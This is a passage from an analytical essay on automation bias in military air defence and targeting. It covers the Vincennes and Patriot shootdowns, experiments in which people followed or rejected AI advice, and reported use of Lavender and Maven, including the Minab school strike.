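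Stress probably contributed too. The crew were in their first battle, with one gun jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment to the floor. On the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain judged the same aircraft to be no threat, and some of his crew recognised a regular flight to Dubai. The comparison is not quite fair, because the airliner was not heading for the Sides, the frigate was not in the gun battle, and the crews gave these accounts after they knew what had happened. Still, people could reach the right answer with the information available.

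The displays made it easier to make mistakes, because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a smaller display, remember it and compare it with the next reading. Crowe recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

Some of the crew may also have read correct data for the wrong aircraft. The ship first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, and later as 4131. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew reported for the airliner. But the operator looked at it for only five seconds, and the timeline gives just one altitude for it, 11,900 feet, so this is at most a partial explanation.

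The correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. Crowe thought this one fact was unlikely to have determined the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching the ship and ignoring its warnings. Crist's view seems more plausible, since Rogers had already held fire once when the evidence was incomplete, but nobody can test it.

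### Two services and similar machines

Kahn and colleagues use the two cases to argue that an organisation can create habits of reliance. Patriot and Aegis have similar automatic functions, and both can fire without an order from a person. In their account, the Army built its training and procedures around the system's decisions, while the Navy built them around the judgement of sailors. On an Aegis ship, several people work on identifying an aircraft, and they can identify it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

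The evidence on the Army is good. The manual that made automatic mode the default came out before the 2003 war, and both the British board and the Defense Science Board describe crews who had learned to trust the software.

The evidence on the Navy is weaker and comes mainly from a training manual published in 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident. The manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction. But when time is short, it tells crews to assume that an aircraft giving no correct reply is an enemy, which could lead them to shoot down an airliner.

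The 1988 investigation supports Kahn and colleagues' description of the Navy better than the manual does. Rogers did not normally use his own readout, because he thought his operators were better trained to interpret it. For operations in the Gulf, he had put his best air-defence officer beside him to filter reports and recommend action. An inexperienced officer took over that officer's previous post, and Crist thought the change had removed a second check on the information. The Vincennes therefore relied heavily on people, as Kahn and colleagues argue, but this does not mean its crew were sceptical of Aegis.

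The two cases show that either habit can end in disaster, but they do not show which does so more often. The incidents were 15 years apart and involved different weapons, threats and tasks. A fair comparison would also need to count the times each service's crews correctly held fire or shot down an attacker.

### What changed afterwards

The Navy's inquiry led to more work on displays and stress than to disciplinary action. Crist sent a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false altitude, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Besides changes to the altitude display, Crowe wanted the captain to be able to pick out crucial information, and senior officers to confirm important reports before a launch. Kahn and colleagues note that researchers in a later Navy programme on decisions under stress blamed the Aegis interface and confirmation bias,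 among other causes.

After the loss of the Tornado, the British commander who reviewed the inquiry called for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and for a cockpit warning whenever the IFF equipment failed. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, has since drawn lessons for Australia's new air-defence missiles from the case.

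The Defense Science Board asked for larger changes to Patriot: better IFF, safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, and software, displays and training that gave operators more control. These recommendations are not evidence of how crews behave today. An operator who uses that control to check every target may be too slow in a heavy missile attack. More control also helps only if operators have information to base a decision on, and a Patriot crew with an extra approval button but no data link would have known no more about the Tornado.

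### How sure a crew must be

Crews can kill friends or civilians if they fire wrongly, and may die themselves if they wrongly hold fire. Suppose firing at a harmless aircraft would kill F people and sparing a hostile one would kill H. Firing then saves lives on average only if the probability that the target is hostile is greater than F / (F + H). For an aircraft with two people on board and a battery that would lose ten, the threshold is 2/12, or 17%. If the target could be either an airliner carrying 290 people or a fighter whose attack would kill 30 sailors, the threshold is 290/320, or 91%. Rogers therefore needed to be much surer of his target than the Patriot crew did. This calculation counts every life equally and leaves out the wider consequences of losing a ship or starting a war.

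Neither crew had much time to verify the threat. The Patriot crew had about a minute. Rogers knew of the threat for about four minutes, but the gunboats occupied him for most of that time, leaving him less than a minute for the final decision. His officers could have checked the aircraft's altitude at a glance, but it was too far away to identify by sight.

A crew that fires usually finds out what it hit, but by then a mistake has already killed people, and real engagements are too rare for crews to learn by trial and error. They therefore learn mostly from exercises, in which the organisers decide how many targets are hostile. If most targets in an exercise are enemy missiles, crews will learn to trust the system's "missile" label, which may usually be wrong when thousands of friendly aircraft are flying.

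The Vincennes crew had not been in combat before that day, though they had trained for missile, aircraft and small-boat attacks. In one exercise, they had to pick out attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic. But because the ship deployed early, they missed two exercises designed for ships going to the Gulf.

Experience in the Gulf could also mislead crews. In the month before the shootdown, US forces issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one control centre's area in about a week that summer. A sailor who judged by the challenges would expect a suspicious aircraft to be military.

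Exercises can reveal technical faults as well as train people, but this helps only if someone acts on the results. The Defense Science Board notes that the encrypted IFF used in Iraq had already performed poorly in many training exercises. The Board could not understand why nobody had provided the support to fix it.

How much a crew should trust a system also depends on how often it is wrong. The Aegis data were accurate throughout the incident, but the crew had no quick way to tell that the Mode II signal did not come from the airliner. For Patriot, neither the British summary nor the American one reports how often the system misclassified friendly aircraft that crews then left alone. Without that number, nobody outside the military can work out how much crews should have trusted its classifications.

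## Target identification experiments with the public and with cadets

Several teams have built simple versions of an air-defence crew's task, in which people tell friend from enemy with help from an AI. In these experiments, unlike in the Patriot shootdowns, researchers can choose how often the AI is wrong and record a person's answer before and after its advice. Most participants were students or members of the public, who are easier to recruit than soldiers.

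### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's. The two sides' aircraft differed in the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. Participants practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten more, with some of the features partly or fully hidden.

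After most answers, participants got a second opinion from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing and training. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and could not change their answer. The advice was right half the time, at random, regardless of how the adviser was described.

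Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it contradicted about half of all first answers, regardless of how good participants were at the task. If nobody changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, participants changed about 46% of the answers it disagreed with. This is close to the rate in the ear infection study, where people switched to the AI's answer about half the time.

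The description of the adviser made surprisingly little difference. Participants were less than 2 percentage points more likely to change their answer when the AI was described as well tested. Their own skill mattered more. Those who got all five practice aircraft wrong changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% among those who got all five right.

However, most participants had little skill at the task. They identified an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would produce 2.5. A participant who is right 53% of the time and always adopts random advice will be right 50% of the time, so taking the advice only slightly lowers her accuracy. The experiment therefore shows how readily people take advice on a task they can barely do, but an air-defence operator should be better at it.

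### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, those who know a little to overestimate it, and those who know a lot to rely on it about the right amount. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a superficial grasp of a subject are overconfident about it. To test the idea, the researchers scored participants from 0 to 1 on their knowledge of AI (two quiz questions), familiarity with it, and experience with programming and with products that use AI. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant changed an answer after advice from the AI.

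| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn read the combined figures as slight algorithm aversion among people with the least background in AI, automation bias among those in the middle and a better balance among those with the most. The rise and fall is statistically significant, but it does not justify those labels. The figures combine responses to right and wrong advice, so a switching rate of 25% is not in itself too high, nor is 20% too low. The people with the most background in AI also changed their answers less often than the people the researchers call averse.

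The 16% is also doubtful, because it applies to a perfect score, which nobody had. In the equation the researchers fitted, the log-odds of changing an answer equal a constant plus 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*², where *x* is the combined score. If the probability is 20% at a score of 0, it peaks at 25% when *x* is about 0.42 and falls to 16% at a score of 1. At 0.86, the highest score in the researchers' summary of the data, it is about 19%, almost the same as at 0. Few people scored near 0.86. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The data therefore support a modest rise and fall of about 5 percentage points, but provide little evidence about experts.

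Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from participants who did badly in practice. When they changed an answer on the AI's advice, the change was from wrong to right about 50% of the time for those with the least background in AI and nearly 70% of the time for those with the most. Those with more background were apparently better at telling good advice from bad. It isn't obvious why knowing about AI would help, since the advice was random and participants could tell which advice was wrong only by looking at the aircraft. People who know more about AI may have paid more attention to the pictures.

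### West Point cadets

In May 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

There were reasons to expect cadets to do either worse or better. Officers under pressure to decide quickly might hand decisions to a machine, and those who know their own limits might expect too much of it. But cadets also learn about AI and military technology, and they know they may one day use such systems in combat.

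The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, and were both more enthusiastic about it and more wary of it. Cadets who agreed that AI has many beneficial uses outnumbered those who disagreed by about 88 percentage points, compared with 73 points among the public. But the public agreed, by 27 points, that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets disagreed by 7 points.

Cadets were also less easily swayed by wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues counted mistakes only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the AI against the picture. They report that cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice far more often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. The researchers conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, but the figures for rejecting correct advice are misleading.

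### What the percentages count

The article says the trials are those in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it reports about twice as many trials as that would give. Each participant had five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved advice from the AI. That gives 236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524 easy rounds with AI advice for the cadets, and about 1,560 for the public. The article reports 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is close to all of these rounds.

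The reported percentages are therefore almost certainly shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. About half of it was wrong, so the rates can be recalculated separately for wrong and right advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
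| Estimated rounds with each kind of advice | 796 | 258 |
| Share of wrong advice followed | about 18% | about 8% |
| Share of right advice counted as rejected | about 90% | about 89% |

The 18% and 8% are the over-reliance rates as defined at the start. They agree with the researchers' own statistical model, which uses only rounds with wrong advice and estimates that the public followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. After the correction, cadets still followed wrong advice less often than the public, but both groups followed it at about twice the headline rates.

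The 90% cannot be the share of good advice that people turned down. The article reports 229 rejections, but cadets could reject a correction only when their first answer was wrong. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the easy rounds, their first answer was wrong in only about 60 of the 258 rounds with correct advice. Even if they had been guessing, it would have been wrong in about 129.

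The likely explanation is that the researchers counted anyone who did not change their answer as rejecting the advice. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would then count as averse to algorithms. She belongs under correct reliance in the earlier table of four outcomes. Most of the supposed rejections must be cases like hers, so they can't show that aversion was more common than automation bias.

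They also don't show that cadets and the public were equally averse. Cadets' first answers were wrong less often, so they had fewer chances to accept a correction. Two groups could keep their first answers equally often but respond quite differently to good advice. To compare the groups, the researchers would need to report how often people in each one changed a wrong first answer when the AI gave the right one.

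The same problem affects the figures for wrong advice, but here it makes the cadets look worse than they were. People who gave the wrong answer first could not be misled by an AI that agreed with them. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, the public gave up a correct answer in about 35% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it, and the cadets in about 10%. These estimates are rough because participants had no time limit during practice, but the gap between the public and the cadets is probably wider than in the unadjusted figures.

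### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) makes a stronger claim, although the study did not test any training. Every cadet had West Point's education and nobody in the comparison group did, so the study cannot separate the effect of that education from other differences between the groups. The trial of Pakistani physicians could not isolate the effect of training either, because all of them had taken one course on AI.

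Cadets differ from the public in many other ways. West Point selects its students, and those who volunteered for the experiment earned a small amount of course credit. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right during practice, compared with 52% for the public. Someone who can see that an aircraft has an enemy's tail can reject advice that it is friendly without being sceptical of AI in general, and cadets could often identify the aircraft themselves.

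After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI, the odds that a cadet followed wrong advice were still about 61% lower (95% interval 19% to 81%). The interval is wide because cadets made only 20 such mistakes. The practice score, out of five, is a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for it may have removed only part of the effect of skill. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets.

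The adjustment left out nationality and the date. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task has not changed and that the average person still knows little about AI. But chatbots became widely used in those three years, and many people have since seen an AI give a confident wrong answer. American students of the same age, tested in the same month, would have been a better comparison.

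Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers called the adviser well tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a well-tested system is sensible if the description is true. In this experiment, however, the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other, so the cadets were basing their trust on a description that didn't reflect accuracy.

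Neither group responded significantly differently to an AI adviser than to a human one. What the researchers call automation bias may therefore be mostly a willingness to take advice. The same may be true of the physicians who were misled about equally by an AI and a human expert.

The design also could not measure omission errors, such as an air-defence crew failing to notice an attacker that the system had not flagged. Participants had no opportunity to reconsider in rounds without advice, so the experiment could not show whether anyone had stopped looking because the AI gave no advice.

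### A robot that disagreed at random

People deferred to advice more often in an experiment where they had no way to check it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph indicated whether enemies or civilians were there. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

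A robot then gave its opinion. It had introduced itself by saying that it could process such images but might make mistakes. In fact, it could not see them. It agreed with the participant in half the rounds and disagreed in the rest, regardless of whether the participant was right. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Participants got no feedback during the task on whether their answers were correct. Before the task, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the destruction left by a drone strike, and urged them to take the task seriously.

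| | Students in the laboratory | American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The drops in accuracy of 18 and 24 percentage points apply only to rounds in which the robot disagreed with the participant. Participants almost never changed an answer that the robot agreed with, so the loss over all 12 rounds was about half as large, which is still serious given that the robot had no information.

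The students kept some ability to tell when the robot was wrong. If they had changed a random 58.3% of the answers it disagreed with, they would have ended up 46% correct instead of 53.8%. The same calculation for the online participants gives 45%, which is higher than the 41.3% they achieved. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that these participants, too, were less likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one.

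Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. The participants did follow advice that deserved no weight, but they had little reason to suspect that it was unreliable. On a scale from 1 to 5, the online group rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 and their own at 2.9. Someone who half remembers a symbol and believes the robot was built to recognise such images should probably defer to it. The participants' mistake was in their ratings, which they could not easily correct without feedback.

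The participants did have one clue to the robot's accuracy, which was how often it disagreed with them. A person who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a perfect robot in only about three rounds out of 12, and this robot disagreed in six. A participant who knew her own accuracy could have worked out that the robot was no better than chance. But participants didn't know their own accuracy, so frequent disagreement could equally have meant that they were bad at the task.

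Uncertainty explains much of who changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Students who kept their answer had initially rated their confidence at 66 out of 100, compared with 49 among those who changed it. The robot's appearance mattered much less. Students responded the same way to a life-sized humanoid in the room as to its image on a screen. Online participants changed their answers 68% of the time when a talking humanoid disagreed with them, and 65% of the time when the disagreement came from a machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

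Participants were more willing to spare a target they had first thought hostile than to attack one they had first thought civilian. This suggests that they took the simulated deaths somewhat seriously, and that bad advice to hold fire may be more persuasive than bad advice to shoot. They still deferred to the robot, but no human gave advice in the experiment, so they might have deferred to a human stranger just as often.

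### Video clips from a checkpoint

Australian researchers tested a more realistic aid and found no effect. Their paper, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues), starts from a dispute among military ethicists. Optimists expect AI to reduce mistakes and civilian deaths, while pessimists fear that soldiers will blame the machine when things go wrong and gradually lose the ability to make moral decisions for themselves. Both sides assume that soldiers will take notice of the AI's output.

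The researchers showed 12 short films to each of 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol from 500 metres away. In each film an unknown person appeared, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a phone or camera, and the cadet could shoot by clicking a mouse. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some films showed a box and a name around each object, as object-recognition software does, and in some of these films the names were wrong.

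Neither kind of label detectably changed how often cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes. That seems likely, because a cadet who can see a rifle learns nothing from the label "rifle" and can dismiss the label "camera". The labels also named objects without recommending shooting, so cadets still had to judge what the person intended.

The experiment is too small to rule out an effect that would matter in combat. The cadets made about 970 decisions. If these were split evenly between the two kinds of label and no label, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of up to about ten percentage points. Dobos and colleagues warn against concluding that such aids will make no difference on a real battlefield. The labels would be most valuable in poor light or at long range, where a soldier could not easily tell whether they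 were right.

### Officers and serving personnel

Researchers studying people further into their careers have mostly asked them what they think of AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a hypothetical system and measures how much each one changes people's answers. He varied nine features, covering how the military uses a technology, with what results and under whose oversight, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Modern War Institute essay on the research.

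The officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, left a person with some control and was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members were generally doubtful about working with AI in a hypothetical war against a major rival.

Lushenko argues that his findings contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. They do contradict the idea that officers hold uncritical attitudes, but nobody in the survey had to accept or reject a recommendation. Attitudes do not reliably predict what people do with a recommendation, as the airline pilots with the false fire warning showed. The survey is therefore better evidence about which systems officers would want to adopt than about how they would use them.

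A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), did ask military personnel to make decisions. In its two experiments, 2,015 Israeli participants used a replica of an AI system for selecting targets. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers than if it came from the AI. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information.

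This is good evidence that the participants preferred human sources. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), it is also strong evidence of algorithm aversion. But the preference was a mistake only if the AI's targets were at least as reliable, and a comparison of approval rates does not establish that. For the same reason, the study is weak evidence against automation bias. If people approved 80% of bad strikes proposed by an AI and 85% of equally bad ones proposed by an officer, they would look averse to the AI while still relying on it far too much.

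This also helps to reconcile the Israeli result with the seemingly contradictory drone experiment. Holbrook and colleagues measured how often people gave way to a robot, with no human adviser for comparison. The Israeli study measured whether people accepted advice less from an AI than from a human. A person can give way to a robot most of the time and to a human even more often. Shereshevsky cautions that the findings come from a single study with clear limitations, and calls for research on the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less.

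### Students as substitutes for soldiers

The public's error rates are not a sound estimate of the military's. In Horowitz and Kahn's later study, cadets were far better at identifying aircraft than people of the same age and followed wrong advice less than half as often. Horowitz and Kahn had defended their use of the general public because identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel and they saw no reason to expect soldiers to do it differently.

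Public samples are more informative about what makes people in general rely on an aid. People with poor practice scores changed their minds more often in the aircraft experiment, as did the least confident people in the drone experiment. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily misled by a wrong suggestion. Since the pattern appears in such different groups, soldiers who are unsure of what they see will probably rely on an aid more too. Whether people could check the advice seems to matter in a similar way.

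| | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobos and colleagues | Australian officer cadets | Yes, the object was on the screen | No detectable effect |
| Kahn and colleagues, easy rounds | West Point cadets | Yes, from the aircraft's shape | Followed about 8% of wrong advice |
| Kahn and colleagues, easy rounds | Young members of the public | Yes, but many could barely do the task | Followed about 18% of wrong advice |
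| Holbrook and colleagues | Students and online adults | No, only from memory | Changed 58% and 67% of contradicted answers |

The last row has a different denominator from the two above it, and the experiments differ in many ways besides how easy the advice was to check. The table is still consistent with Lyell and Coiera's emphasis on how hard advice is to verify. On this view, the Patriot crew's situation was more like that of the students with the robot than that of the Australian cadets watching a man with a rifle.

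Cadets are a better substitute for soldiers than the public is, but they have not yet served in the units that use these systems. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers. These groups might do better because they have more experience, or worse because they have learned less about AI.

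Operators also work within an organisation, and Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures that instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than it deserves can lead to disaster even if no individual is biased. The Army gave its Patriot crews roughly that instruction. An online survey of individuals can't reproduce months of drill, a commander's expectations or fear of an incoming missile. A military also wouldn't knowingly field an aid that was wrong half the time, and operators might check a more accurate one less closely.

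Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also had to commit to an answer before they got any advice, as some did in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. A real crew may lack this safeguard. A Patriot operator sees the system's classification together with the target. People who have not first settled on their own answer may follow wrong advice more often than the participants in these experiments did, although the Australian cadets also saw the labels from the start and do not seem to have been swayed by them.

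## AI-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments judged one target at a time. Armies now also use decision aids to draw up long lists of people and buildings to attack, and officers then approve or reject the targets. Israel reportedly used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, and the United States used the Maven Smart System in its 2026 war with Iran. Most public information about how officers used these systems comes from anonymous sources.

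### From sensor data to a strike

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to apply AI to drone footage and other intelligence, and the company Palantir now supplies its main software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works. In 2024, the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew data from 179 sources, such as drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision programs search the images for potential targets and mark each with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts are responsible for confirming these labels. When a user selects a target, the system proposes ways to strike it and compares them by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

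Maven also includes a large language model, which answers analysts' questions and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. In the Iran war, this model was Anthropic's Claude. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude also ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

Common Dreams explains that Israel's Gospel system marks buildings and its Lavender system marks people. According to an essay in +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, such systems rank people and buildings by how likely they are to be connected with militant organisations. Someone must choose a cut-off to turn the ranking into a target list. A lower cut-off produces more targets, including more mistaken ones.

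### What officers said about Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* gave the first detailed account of the Lavender system in April 2024. Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for the article. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without having to find out why it had marked someone or examine the underlying intelligence.

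According to Longreads (2024), which quotes the article, one officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The officers said they knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives two examples of mistakes from the investigation: a person with the same name as a Hamas member, and a person who had inherited a phone number. If the account is accurate, the review was hardly a check at all, because confirming that the target was male would catch either mistake only if the person happened to be a woman.

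The Israeli military disputes this picture and says that the data are only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to The Inquirer. In an April 2024 statement, the military also denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Guardian published similar claims to +972's, but The Conversation points out that both reports relied on the same sources, so the Guardian report does not confirm +972's. The first-hand accounts of six officers are good evidence of what happened around them, but weaker evidence of how the whole army worked.

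If 10% of the 37,000 marks were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people by mistake. It is unclear how many of them the army attacked. Militants were a small minority of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people, so even a small rise in how often Lavender wrongly marked other people would greatly increase the share of mistakes on its list. A 10% share means that it wrongly marked only about one in 600 people who were not militants. If it wrongly marked one in 200, and found as many real militants, about a quarter of its list would be mistakes. Nobody outside the army has published a check of the 10% figure.

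### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have managed before they had it. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports a total of 13,000 airstrikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well Maven had performed.

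A thousand strikes in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but officers could have spent longer than that approving each target, because many people worked at once and planners had chosen many of the targets in advance.

Faster work is not necessarily careless. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven at its start, said that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On those figures, an hour's work included less than two minutes of analysis, so software that collected the data could cut the hour to a few minutes without reducing the time spent on analysis. CSIS likewise argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it infers this from how the system works and gives no error rates. Analysts who collect data by hand may also notice things they would miss in a finished display, such as the age of a photograph.

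The public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer figure.

There is little evidence on whether such systems protect civilians. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter, cites figures from the monitoring group Airwars on American strikes in Somalia. Airwars documented 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived there, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. The minimum number of deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. The United States also loosened its targeting rules in Somalia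 during that period, so Maven may not have caused the increase.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from more than two dozen anonymous current and former US officials.

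The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. By 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. That listing went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day.

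The officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff had relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

If the officials are right, this was an omission error like those in the flight simulator. But the students' aid was meant to raise alerts, whereas CENTCOM's staff may have been reassured by the lack of alerts from a system that did not issue them.

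Other former officials reject the emphasis on AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), they say that people had put the base on a target list compiled over decades and failed to notice that part of it had become a school. AI might even have prevented the strike, since computer vision can compare old and new satellite images. A simple internet search would also have found the school. These sources are mostly anonymous too, and they spoke in March, months before Bloomberg published its findings.

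The two accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake, and others may have failed to look for it because they thought Maven would. Nobody can say whether staff without Maven would have caught it. Albergotti notes that reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones had little reason to doubt the site's label. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, has said that humans make the final decisions about what to strike.

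So far, no published inquiry has tied the strike to reliance on AI. Bloomberg's sources say the Pentagon's investigators found that over-reliance was one of several causes, but the Pentagon has not released their report. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to hold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A UN fact-finding mission published a report in September that found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It also concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, which is a failure whether or not AI contributed to it.

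Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The new feature had already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Staff can now rely on these warnings, but they will also need to know how often the feature misses something.

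### Individual bias or command policy?

An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may be trusting the machine too much. She may also be doing what her commanders want, because they have decided how many mistakes they will accept.

The experiments support individual bias as an explanation, because people followed unreliable advice although nobody ordered them to. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Guardian that the system "made it easier" to carry out large numbers of strikes. This recalls the students in the flight simulator, who followed more wrong directives if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility. The CENTCOM reports fit this explanation even better, because none of them describes an order to treat Maven as a check on old intelligence. Palantir says that identifying such problems was not its job, so the staff seem to have formed a false belief about the software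 themselves.

The case for command policy as the explanation rests on what superiors allowed and required. Fortune (2024) reports that Israel had historically permitted assassinations only after a thorough assessment showed that the target was a senior Hamas operative. By the officers' account, the army dropped that standard after the attack of 7 October 2023, approved Lavender's lists wholesale and knew the error rate. It had alternatives, since 100 officers working 12 hours a day could have spent an hour checking each of 37,000 people in about a month.

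A commander who accepts an error rate of 10% accepts one wrongly marked person for every nine marked correctly, not counting relatives and neighbours who die in the same building. An officer who applies that ratio is not misjudging the machine's accuracy, though people can object to the ratio on moral or legal grounds.

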